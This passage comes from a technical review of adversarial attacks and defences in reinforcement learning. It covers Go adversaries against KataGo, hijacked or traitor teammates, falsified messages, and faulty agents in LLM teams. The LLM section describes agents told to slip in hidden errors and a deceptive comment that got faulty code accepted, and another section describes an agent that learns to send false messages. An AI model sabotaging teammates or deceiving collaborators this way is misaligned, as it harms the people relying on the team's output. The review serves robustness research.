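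In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer ring attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% and the ring attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then gave an older ring adversary 293 more GPU-days of training. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games.

In their second defence, iterated adversarial training, the victim, a copy of KataGo, trains until its win rate against the current adversary levels off, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trains against the improved victim, and the cycle repeats. The final victim had trained against nine adversaries, the original ring adversary and those from the first eight rounds, and it beat them all. But at 4,096 visits it lost most games to the adversary from the ninth round, which it had never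 trained against.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never played the victims from earlier rounds. It found another kind of ring attack and won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence gave substantial protection against this adversary when the victim searched more. The defence also seems to have made the victim weaker at ordinary Go, since the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games with equal search.

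The third defence replaced the convolutional network used in KataGo and similar programs with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play and estimate that it matches top human players at 32,768 visits. An adversary trained against it still won 78% of games when the transformer used twice as many visits.

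The 467% in the table makes this last attack look more compute-intensive than it was, because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days and most of the adversary's compute had gone into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack took about 409 GPU-days. Without that adaptation, the original adversary still won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable to ring positions.

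These results make it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might behave differently. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that plays only against copies of itself may rarely see the positions it needs to correct its mistake. They did not test this by training a Go program in another way.

### Why stopping a known attack was not enough

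Over the nine rounds, repairing the victims took 282 GPU-days of training, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. However, each repair covered too little. Training against one adversary makes that adversary lose, but the victim stays just as exploitable if another adversary does nearly as well.

A person can see that the ring attacks all use the same trick. The small group inside the ring has few liberties and cannot defend itself, so the player under attack can capture it before the ring is in danger. Someone who understands this can stop every version. The victims in the nine rounds trained against rings that varied in size, location and the shapes inside them, and still lost to the next variation. They seem to have learned to handle particular patterns but not the general rule.

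Timing also favours the attacker, which can search indefinitely for remaining weaknesses after the victim's training ends. An adaptive attack on an image classifier has the same advantage.

### Was KataGo superhuman?

Whether KataGo counts as superhuman depends partly on what the word means. KataGo plays far better than any person against opponents who play ordinary Go, and Pelrine's wins don't change that. But they do show that "superhuman" can't mean that no human can beat it. One response is that a program that loses to a known trick was never superhuman. "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs", a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, takes this view in its title.

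Tseng and colleagues offer a stricter standard, which they call human robustness. Under this standard, a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if there is no point at which that person, without hindsight, would reliably and deliberately do much better. KataGo does not meet this standard because an amateur could save the ring almost every time. The observer helps the person by choosing the moment, but the person still has to find the right move, which is easy in this case.

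They also measure robustness by the compute needed to train a successful adversary. Repeating a program's entire training would produce an equal opponent, which wins half its games, so a 50% win rate should never require more compute than the victim's own training. An adversary trained with only 9% of KataGo's compute won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. By this measure too, KataGo is much less secure than its playing strength suggests.

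### Would more training be enough?

Some evidence suggests that more adversarial training would help. KataGo's developer used attack positions in at most a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games, and even this made later attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary won 97% of games against the undefended program, while none of the new adversaries in the table won more than 75% against a defended KataGo. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues also think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate them.

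But the nine rounds don't show steady progress towards that point. Three of the earlier victims looked robust, but the ninth-round adversary beat all of them, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training. Rings are also a narrow class of attack, which doesn't include the gift attack. More rounds of the same training would probably keep making attacks harder, but a complete defence seems to need a victim that generalizes better from the attacks it has seen. It might help to use training methods that aim more directly at equilibrium, or to update the victim while attackers are still practising against it.

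The Go results are strong evidence that high average skill doesn't guarantee good worst-case play. Go should be a favourable case for robustness, since the adversary can make only legal moves and self-play already rewards an agent for beating its opponent. One clear counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee, but not to show how common such weaknesses are. Most of the Go programs tested learned in similar ways, and Wang and colleagues accept that these programs may be unusually vulnerable.

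Ordinary use is also a poor way to find this kind of weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the passing mistake or the ring before their adversaries did.

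## What can one hostile or broken teammate do to a cooperating team?

KataGo practised against opponents that were trying to win, but a cooperating team usually trains without any hostile player. Each agent learns its part alongside teammates learning theirs, so it gets little practice with a teammate that works against it or stops working.

### An optimal team can be fragile

A team's best joint policy guarantees no minimum return once one member changes its behaviour, unlike an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose two warehouse robots keep meeting head-on in an aisle, and each can swerve to its own right or its own left. If both swerve right or both swerve left, they pass each other and the team earns 1. If one swerves right and the other left, they collide and the team loses 10. A robot can also stop and let the other find a way round, which earns 0.

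Two robots have an optimal policy if both always swerve right or both always swerve left. But a robot from a right-swerving pair would collide every time with one from a left-swerving pair, so each robot relies on its partner's exact behaviour, not just its skill. If one robot in a right-swerving pair breaks down and swerves at random, the team's average score falls from 1 to −4.5. If it turns hostile and always swerves left, the average falls to −10. A test with random faults would therefore reveal only half of the possible damage.

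In general, if $\pi^*$ is the team's optimal joint policy and member $i$ turns hostile, the team's return can fall to

$$\min_{\pi^i} J(\pi^i, \pi^{-i,*})$$

Maximizing $J(\pi^*)$ puts no lower limit on this number. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska et al., 2020) suggests that cooperation itself makes a team more vulnerable to the failure of one member. Testing this hypothesis directly would require comparing teams whose members depend on each other to different degrees.

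### Training together and acting alone

Most of the victims in this research learned by centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, a central program can use every agent's observations and actions, and often the full state of the environment. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. The central program helps assign credit when a team shares one reward, because it is hard to tell from the reward alone which agent's action earned it.

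QMIX, a widely used method of this kind, gives each agent $i$ a network that estimates $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, the value of action $a_i$ given the agent's own history of observations $h_i$. A second network, which runs only during training, mixes these values into an estimate for the whole team:

$$Q_{\text{team}} = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_N; s), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{team}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

The condition on the right means that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. So if each agent picks the action it rates highest, their combined choices maximize the team's estimated value. VDN, a simpler method, adds the agents' values. MAPPO, another common method, adjusts the agents' policies directly, using a central value function.

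All these methods fit each agent to the teammates it trained with. A robot's $Q_i$ may give a high value to waiting beside a heavy load because a partner nearly always came to help during training. If the partner's battery dies, that value is wrong, and the central program is no longer there to correct it.

### Altering what one member sees

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues attacked a team in StarCraft II by altering only one member's observations. Many wrong actions make little difference, so the adversary has to work out which mistakes by that agent will hurt the whole team.

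The attack therefore has two steps. The adversary first uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that picks the most harmful action for the victim to take in each situation. It then computes an adversarial example that makes the victim take that action. This second step requires access to the victim's network. PA-AD later divided the work similarly between its director and its actor.

The attack reduced the team's average reward from 20 to 9.4, and the team lost every game. In this benchmark, a team earns reward for damaging enemy units, so it can score 9.4 without winning. The researchers also tested a victim that acted at random.

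| Actions of one team member | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 99.8% |
| Random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Chosen by the learned adversary | 9.35 to 9.39 | 0% |

(The paper's abstract gives the normal win rate as 98.9%, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Random actions alone account for about 84% of the lost reward and nearly all the lost games. The main result is therefore mostly evidence that the team couldn't cope with losing a useful member, and only partly that the attack was clever. The win rate is also a poor basis for comparison, because an adversary can't push it much below 3.4%.

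### Taking over one member

An adversary that controls a teammate's policy can mislead the rest of the team through its actions alone, as the contorted blocker misled the runner. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) developed one such attack, AMI, in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*. The adversary controls one agent and cannot access the victims' weights or rewards. It can use the full game state during training, but has only its own observations during the attack.

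The adversary needs a measure of how much it influences each victim. One candidate is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the adversary's action $a^\alpha$ reduces uncertainty about the next action $a_i^\nu$ of victim $i$. Leaving out the current state and the victims' current actions, which both terms take as known, the definition is

$$I(a^\alpha; a_i^\nu) = H(a_i^\nu) - H(a_i^\nu \mid a^\alpha)$$

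Mutual information is symmetric, which makes it a poor objective for an attack. Because the victims' policies are fixed, the adversary can most easily increase it by adapting its own actions to predict what the victims would have done anyway, without changing their behavior.

Li and colleagues trace this problem to the second term and remove it. The first term is highest when the victim's actions, averaged over everything the adversary might do, are spread evenly over all the possibilities. An even spread is seldom the most harmful behaviour, so they replace it with a target $\mathcal{D}_i$ for each victim:

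$$I_i = d\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{a} \sim \pi^\alpha}\big[p_\phi(a_i^\nu \mid s, \tilde{a}, \mathbf{a}^\nu)\big],\; \mathcal{D}_i\Big)$$

The network $p_\phi$ predicts the victim's next action from the state $s$, a possible action $\tilde{a}$ by the adversary and the victims' current actions $\mathbf{a}^\nu$. The adversary trains this network by watching the victims play. The score $d$ rises as the predicted behaviour gets closer to the target. It doesn't subtract what the victim would have done without the adversary, so a high score alone doesn't prove that the adversary caused the victim's action.

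A second learning agent, the "targeted adversarial oracle", chooses the targets. It tries different combinations of target actions and learns which ones lead to the worst results for the team over the whole game. The adversary's reward at each step is its ordinary reward plus a bonus for moving the victims towards their targets:

$$r = r^\alpha + \lambda \sum_i I_i$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the attack by Gleave and colleagues, applied to a team.

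The tests of AMI covered six StarCraft II battles and six tasks in which several agents each control some of the joints of one simulated robot. AMI did better than four earlier attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks. In a battle of ten units against eleven, the adversary drew some of the victims off course, so that they reached the enemy in two groups and fired at scattered targets instead of concentrating on one. Moving north or shooting at a different enemy is a minor mistake for a single unit, but the combination loses the battle. The tests also support the argument for a one-directional measure, because adding ordinary mutual information to the reward often made the attack weaker than using no influence term at all, and the results got worse as its weight increased.

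Li and colleagues also attacked ten small wheeled robots whose task was to gather in one place. They trained the victims and the adversary in simulation, then ran each attack ten times on the real robots. AMI scored significantly higher than every other attack. Under the other attacks, the adversary drove away and the rest gathered as usual, but under AMI one robot left the group to join the adversary.

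This is valuable evidence that an adversarial policy can still work outside a simulator. But the task was simple, and the attack lured away only one of nine victims. The adversary was rewarded for the distance between all the robots, which it could increase just by driving off alone, so its score overstates its influence on the others. Li and colleagues report no test with a robot that moved at random or stopped.

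### Traitors and a reward for novelty

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) included both tests in *CuDA2*. They trained teams of six or eight StarCraft II units to beat an equal number of enemies, then added one, two or three "traitors" without removing any original members, so the team hadn't lost anyone it needed. The traitors couldn't shoot their teammates, but they could collide with them and break up their formation.

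A traitor's basic reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed. This reward provides little guidance early in training because the traitor can't easily tell which of its movements affected the battle. Chen and colleagues therefore added a novelty reward, known as "curiosity", for pushing the victims into unfamiliar positions, where their policies are more likely to fail.

To measure novelty, the method uses two networks that both take the victims' coordinates as input. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output for the positions that come up in training. Its error is small for familiar positions and large for new ones. If $N(s)$ is this error in state $s$, the traitor's full reward is

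$$r_T = -r_V + \gamma N(s') - N(s)$$

Here $r_V$ is the team's reward and $s'$ is the next state. The traitor's bonus is positive when novelty rises and negative when it falls. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, moving the victims from a state with novelty 1 to one with novelty 4 gives a bonus of about 3, and letting them return gives about −3. Over a whole game the discounted bonuses cancel, apart from a term fixed by the starting state, so the bonus makes the traitor's best policy easier to find without changing it.

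Before training the traitors, the researchers trained the second network on games in which the traitors moved at random. The traitors therefore earn little reward for disruption that a random teammate would cause, and have to cause worse disruption to earn more.

The experiments compared traitors that stood still, moved at random, learned from the reversed team reward alone, or learned from that reward plus a curiosity bonus. Without traitors, the teams of six won nearly every game. Traitors trained with the bonus lowered the win rate at least as much as the other kinds, and their advantage over traitors without it was clearest when there were two or more of them. They collided with their teammates at the start of the battle and then moved back and forth at the edge of the victims' view, while traitors without the bonus tended to run away. Chen and colleagues present the win rates only as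 curves, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

Random failure was a good substitute for a learned attack on the team that Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues studied, but a poorer one here, probably because their team needed the member it lost. If a team can win without a member, a random fault does less harm, and a hostile member has to interfere actively to hurt the team. A team with spare members could therefore pass a test with random faults and still be vulnerable to a learned attack. The gap between random and trained opponents was even wider in You Shall Not Pass.

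### Falsifying messages

A hostile member can also do its own job normally while misleading its teammates through its messages. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021) trained a captured agent to do this. The agent still acts according to its original policy, so its actions look normal, but it sends $m + \delta$ instead of its original message $m$. It learns through reinforcement learning to choose a $\delta$ that reduces the team's reward, with a penalty for changing the message too much. The attack worked against many leading methods for training agents to communicate. Xue and colleagues built a filter that detects suspicious messages and tries to restore them, but they warn that its protection can fade quickly once attackers know about it.

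*Finding the Weakest Link*, by Standen, Kim and Szabo, measures in more detail which messages an outsider should alter. It assumes an attacker who knows the victim's weights and can change a few of the messages that one agent receives. The usual attack makes the victim's preferred action less likely, regardless of which action replaces it. Suppose a robot values three routes at 10, 9.5 and 2. The attack may just push it onto the second route, which leaves the team 0.5 worse off.

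They tried two alternatives. One pushes the victim towards its lowest-valued action, which may be hard to bring about. The other gives each action a weight proportional to how much worse it is than the best:

$$w(a) = \frac{\max_b Q(b) - Q(a)}{\sum_c \big(\max_b Q(b) - Q(c)\big)}$$

In the example, the weights are 0, 0.06 and 0.94, so the attack mainly targets the third route but still gains a little from the second.

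To choose where to attack, the attacker then adds up the absolute values of the gradient over all the numbers in each incoming message. A large total means that a small change to the message should have a large effect. The attacker selects each agent's incoming messages with the highest totals, targets the agent whose selected messages have the largest combined total, and alters those messages when the combined total passes a threshold.

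Standen and colleagues tested these choices on two communication methods in navigation, pursuit and traffic tasks. In almost all the scenarios, choosing messages by gradient did at least as much harm as choosing them at random. However, the full set of improvements often brought no gain, so careful targeting is not always necessary. The "random" attacker chooses messages at random but still designs its changes to do harm, so the comparison shows the value of choosing the right message and does not show how sabotage differs from a noisy radio link.

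A member may also start sending false messages because its incentives change. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) put a self-interested agent into a cooperative team. It learned to send false information, for example about where it was going, while its teammates kept sending true information. This happened only when the agents were competing for limited resources. When the teammates trained further, the false messages stopped hurting them, and the self-interested agent did significantly worse.

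Most of the other attacks were tested on teams that couldn't adapt. *Model and Method*, a paper on attacks during training, argues that such tests may exaggerate the danger, because the team had no reason to expect an attacker. But continued learning can also spread the damage. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) examines agents that learn by exchanging information and moving towards agreement. If one agent ignores what the others send but keeps sending its own information, the whole network ends up maximizing that agent's objective.

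### Teams of language models

The members of a language-model team are usually copies of one general-purpose model with different written instructions, and they communicate in ordinary text. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one member faulty at a time in six such systems, using the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the member's instructions to make it introduce subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts. Average performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each member passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat systems, where members discuss the work as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where one member oversees others. For hierarchical systems, however, the paper's conclusion gives drops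 of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault.

Access to several answers, rather than hierarchy itself, may have protected the hierarchical systems. A healthy member higher up could compare the faulty member's answer with other members' answers to the same question, while in the linear systems the faulty member was the only one writing the code. When Huang, Zhou and colleagues corrupted the members that hand out the work in a linear and a flat system, performance fell further than when they corrupted the members that carry it out. By contrast, *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults, ranks flat teams ahead of both sequential and hierarchical ones. The advantage appeared mainly when the fault occurred as members handed over evidence, because the flat team had an extra route that carried the same evidence. When the fault occurred earlier, at the request stage, success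 rates differed by no more than 0.5%. Both results fit the idea that a second source of the same information matters more than the shape of the organization.

Language models can also check each other's work, which the game-playing agents can't. Sometimes an inserted error improved the result, because another member asked for a correction and the faulty member fixed an older mistake at the same time. In one programming system, telling members to challenge each other and adding an inspector recovered 96.4% of the lost performance. But text also gives a hostile member new ways to deceive the others. A comment claiming that someone had already fixed a bug could lead all six systems to accept faulty code. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticizes a method that selects answers by the confidence each agent reports, since a hostile agent can claim to be certain.

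*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested networks of seven agents with one to six hostile members. The classical limit is that fewer than one third of members can be faulty, which means at most two in a team of seven. Language-model teams often stayed accurate with more than two. This is consistent with the limit, which applies to guarantees against any possible behaviour by faulty members, because the experiment tested only particular kinds of misbehaviour.

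The same caution applies to comparisons with the game experiments, because AMI's adversary practised against its victims until it found what hurt them most, while the saboteurs of Huang, Zhou and colleagues only followed instructions to make mistakes. The language-model results therefore probably understate what a trained saboteur could do. More capable models may also make better saboteurs. Rewriting one member's instructions reduced performance by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and by 18.2% with GPT-4o, which was better at following the order to hide its errors. The danger of depending on one member carries over from the games to language models, but the measured losses and tricks such as blocking a teammate's path do not.

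## Can a single agent be trained or proved to withstand attacks?

A team has less need to tolerate failures if each of its members is hard to attack successfully. Most defences for a single agent optimise its worst-case return, and they differ mainly in what the adversary can disturb. Some are supported only by tests, while others also have a proof, though usually for a simpler agent than the one tested.

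### Training against an adversary that pushes

A robot trained in a simulator may fail in a real warehouse because the floor is slicker or the load heavier than in the simulator. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats such errors as extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, acts like a force opposing the robot's motion where it touches the floor. A policy that can withstand many different forces should therefore cope with many simulator errors.

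Their method, RARL, trains an agent with policy $\mu$ alongside an adversary with policy $\nu$ that pushes on chosen parts of the robot's body. The adversary receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed, so the aim is

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\Big]$$

where $a^1_t$ is the agent's action and $a^2_t$ is the adversary's force. The two take turns learning, and each keeps its policy fixed while the other trains. If the adversary never changed, the agent could overfit to it, as the retrained runners did in You Shall Not Pass.

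The adversary learned some clever attacks. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the adversary tilts the pole further when the cart is still and the pole is already tilted. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart must speed up to keep it from falling and may run out of room. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

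Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task with the RARL adversary and 50 without. In tests without disturbances, the best RARL policy scored about 7% more than the best ordinary one in HalfCheetah and 8% more in Walker, and the two were within about 1% of each other in the other three tasks. They also trained new adversaries against the finished policies. RARL policies held up better against these, and against changes in mass and friction, though the results appear only as charts. The new adversaries were similar to those used in training, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of attack.

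The designer has to choose how strong the adversary is. An adversary with no strength gives ordinary training, while one that is too strong can stop the agent from ever succeeding, so it has nothing to learn from. The two players are also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that an equilibrium is typically hard to find, and tries to make the search easier by also rewarding both players for acting randomly. Researchers still use this two-player formulation, for example in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026).

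### Replacing some of the agent's actions

An adversary could also take over the agent's controls from time to time. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, train for this by letting a hostile action replace the agent's own with a fixed probability $\alpha$ at every step. The combined policy is

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar{\pi}(a \mid s)$$

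where $\bar{\pi}$ is the adversary's policy. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and the warehouse robot's shortest route runs along the edge of a loading dock for five steps. The adversary gets control for at least one of those steps with probability $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%, so a robot trained this way should learn to go round.

Tessler and colleagues proved that their training method converges to the equilibrium value when the computer can do every calculation exactly, as in a small environment. They describe the neural-network version as a heuristic with no such guarantee. They also tried a second kind of attack, in which the adversary shifts every action slightly instead of replacing a few. This is closer to the effect of a constant force, such as extra weight. Against this attack, the best policy may have to be partly random, and the convergence proof does not apply to the training method they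 used.

In most of their simulated robot tasks, both versions did better than ordinary training, whether or not the testers changed the robot's mass or replaced some of its actions with random ones. One likely reason is that the adversary's interference makes the agent explore more. For the version trained with replaced actions, the improvement disappeared when the adversary did not act during training. The main exception was the pole-balancing task, where that version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues had chosen their settings on a different robot, and an adversary with $\alpha = 0.1$ may be too strong for a task that one bad push can end. Random actions are a much milder test than a learned attack, so these results are better evidence of robustness to accidents than to an adversary.

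Training a separate adversary requires extra experience. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, avoid this by estimating the worst-case value directly:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a'+\delta)\big]\Big]$$

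The minimum picks the most harmful small change $\delta$ to the next action. Because $Q_{\text{adv}}$ appears on both sides, the estimate also includes attacks at every later step. Nie and colleagues proved that the exact version of their method converges to the best policy against such attacks. The practical version trains the agent on a weighted mixture of its ordinary and worst-case values. When a change to the policy's weights would raise one value but lower the other, the method removes the conflicting part of each gradient before updating the policy.

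### Making similar observations lead to similar actions

Against an adversary who alters observations, one defence is to train the policy so that a small change in what it sees cannot change its action much. The 2020 work on state-adversarial decision processes by Zhang, Chen and colleagues gives a reason to expect this to help. If $V_\pi(s)$ is the agent's value without an attack and $\tilde{V}_\pi(s)$ is its value under the strongest one, then

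$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}_\pi(s)\big] \le C \, \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

Here $B(s)$ is the set of false states that the adversary may show the agent. The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of actions. It is 0 if the false state leaves the policy unchanged and 1 if it leads to completely different actions. An attack can therefore reduce the agent's expected return by at most a constant times the largest change it can make to the agent's choice of action at any one step.

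The training method adds a penalty for the largest change in the policy that it can find within $B(s)$. This requires an extra calculation for each observation in the training data, but no extra experience and no second agent. A Pong agent trained this way kept winning every point under the ten-step attack that made the undefended agent lose every point.

The bound is proven, but it is rarely useful for long tasks. The constant $C$ depends on the largest possible reward and grows roughly as $2/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $C$ is about 20,000, but the return cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the adversary can shift the action probabilities by no more than about 0.005.

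The method also had no practical way to train against an adversary that plans ahead. Nakanishi and colleagues note that agents trained with it were therefore not robust enough against later, stronger attacks.

### Preparing for an attack that continues

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) to address this weakness. ATLA alternates between training the agent and training an SA-RL adversary that perturbs the agent's observations, much as RARL does with an adversary that applies forces. The agent must therefore cope with an adversary that plans ahead. Sun and colleagues used their own attack, PA-AD, in the same scheme, making the scheme practical for agents that take images as input.

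ATLA's main drawback is that the adversary needs its own runs, which roughly doubles the number of environment steps. ATLA also worked only with on-policy methods, which learn from fresh runs of the current policy and then discard them. Off-policy methods reuse old experience, so they usually need fewer runs. They are hard to combine with ATLA because the adversary has to learn from runs against a fixed agent, and an off-policy agent changes constantly.

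WocaR, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, dispenses with the second set of runs. It trains an additional value function that assumes the adversary will keep choosing the worst action it can bring about:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', a')\Big]$$

The set $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains every action that the policy would take for some false observation within the budget. At the warehouse junction, the route beside the dock had an ordinary value of 8, but a value of −100 with one more attack. An agent that takes $\underline{Q}$ into account would avoid that route, unless its policy was so stable beside the edge that no false image could make it turn the wrong way.

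WocaR combines this worst-case value with the ordinary one during training. It needs fewer environment steps but more computation, because it must work out which actions an attack could cause. With a neural network, it can only approximate that set of actions and the lowest value among them. Liang and colleagues showed that WocaR works off-policy for agents with a few possible actions, as in Atari games, but not for robots whose actions are continuous.

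Nakanishi and colleagues filled that gap in 2025 with a method that needs no separately trained adversary. It can therefore use Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy algorithm widely used for robots, and keep learning from stored experience. The supporting proof covers exact value calculations for a fixed policy, which neural networks only approximate.

### Guarantees from added noise

All these methods can leave a weakness that nobody has found yet. Randomised smoothing instead gives a guarantee that holds against every attack within a stated budget, regardless of the network's internal structure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version for classifiers in 2019, and Kumar, Levine and Feizi extended it to agents in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

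Before the network reads an observation, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in it. The adversary may change the observation at step $t$ by $\delta_t$, but has a limited budget $B$ for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2^2} \le B$$

Suppose the agent succeeds with probability $p$ when it adds the noise and nobody attacks it. Under any attack within the budget, it succeeds with probability at least

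$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The proof works because the noise partly hides the attack. If the adversary's changes are small compared with the noise, the altered observations have nearly the same distribution as the originals, so no event can become much more or less likely. Agents are harder to deal with than classifiers because the adversary can watch how the agent reacts before it chooses the next change. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound holds even then.

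Suppose a delivery robot adds noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ and completes 95% of its deliveries. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) \approx 1.645$, an adversary with a budget of $B = 0.2$ cannot push its success rate below $\Phi(0.645)$, or about 74%. If the budget doubles to 0.4, the guaranteed rate drops to $\Phi(-0.355)$, or about 36%. Because the designer estimates the 95% from a limited number of runs, the calculation should use a lower confidence bound, and the guarantee holds only at that confidence level.

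More noise gives a larger guaranteed budget but degrades the observations, which lowers $p$. This is a serious problem for images. An attack that changes all 28,224 inputs of an Atari agent by 1/255 has an $\ell_2$ size of about 0.66 per frame, or 6.6 over 100 frames. To keep $B/\sigma$ at 1 against this attack, the agent would need noise with a standard deviation of 6.6 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would make the picture unrecognizable. The guarantee is more useful for agents that observe a few numbers, or when the adversary can alter only a few frames.

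### A proof for opponents under partial control

A limit on changes to observations doesn't restrict an opponent that behaves strangely in full view, like the contorted blocker. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, offer a defence with a proof for this case. They assume that an attacker has hijacked a co-player but may control it only part of the time. At each step the co-player follows the attacker's policy $\tilde{\pi}$ with probability $\epsilon$ and its usual policy $\hat{\pi}$ otherwise:

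$$\pi_{\text{co-player}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat{\pi} + \epsilon\,\tilde{\pi}$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, this is the attack by Gleave and colleagues. The formula is the same as for action-robust training, except that the victim is now the other agent.

Partial control limits the damage in principle. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim's value can change by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit reaches 100, the largest possible loss, when $\epsilon$ is only 0.005. Partial control can also be enough for an effective attack. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with RoboSumo, a wrestling game between simulated robots, an attacker with $\epsilon = 0.2$ won as often as one with full control, and its behaviour looked much more normal.

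When two players are trained against each other, they usually learn at the same speed or take turns, and they can cycle through strategies without settling. In Liu and colleagues' defence, the attacker learns much faster than the victim. The attacker therefore stays close to its best attack on the current victim, so each small step by the victim improves its worst-case return.

They proved that, on average over training, the victim's worst-case return approaches the best worst-case return any policy could achieve, and the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The proof covers policies stored as tables, with a separate probability for each action in each state. It also assumes that the game's starting states give the players enough chance to reach the states that matter. Even the best achievable worst-case return may be low, as with the robot that fetches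 only light loads in case its partner is hostile.

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on Kuhn Poker, a three-card game in which a computer can calculate the best attack exactly. Victims trained with a faster attacker were less exploitable than those trained at equal speeds. The team then used neural networks to train victims for RoboSumo. New attackers did worse against the victim trained at two speeds than against victims from equal-speed training, self-play or fictitious play, in which an agent trains against a mixture of past opponents. This held for attackers with 30%, 70% and full control. The RoboSumo results support the method, but the proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

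### How much does robustness cost when nobody attacks?

RARL and action-robust training sometimes improved performance when there was no attack, but training against the strongest observation attacks can sharply reduce it. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary they could find. They tested both under six kinds of disturbance, including random noise, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. The table gives average returns, and "worst" is the lowest average under any of the six.

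| Simulated robot | Budget | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, worst | Robust, no attack | Robust, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

The robust Ant loses less than 4% of its return under attack, but when nobody attacks, its return is only about a third of the ordinary Ant's. Across the four robots, robust training cut the attack-free return by 32% to 72%.

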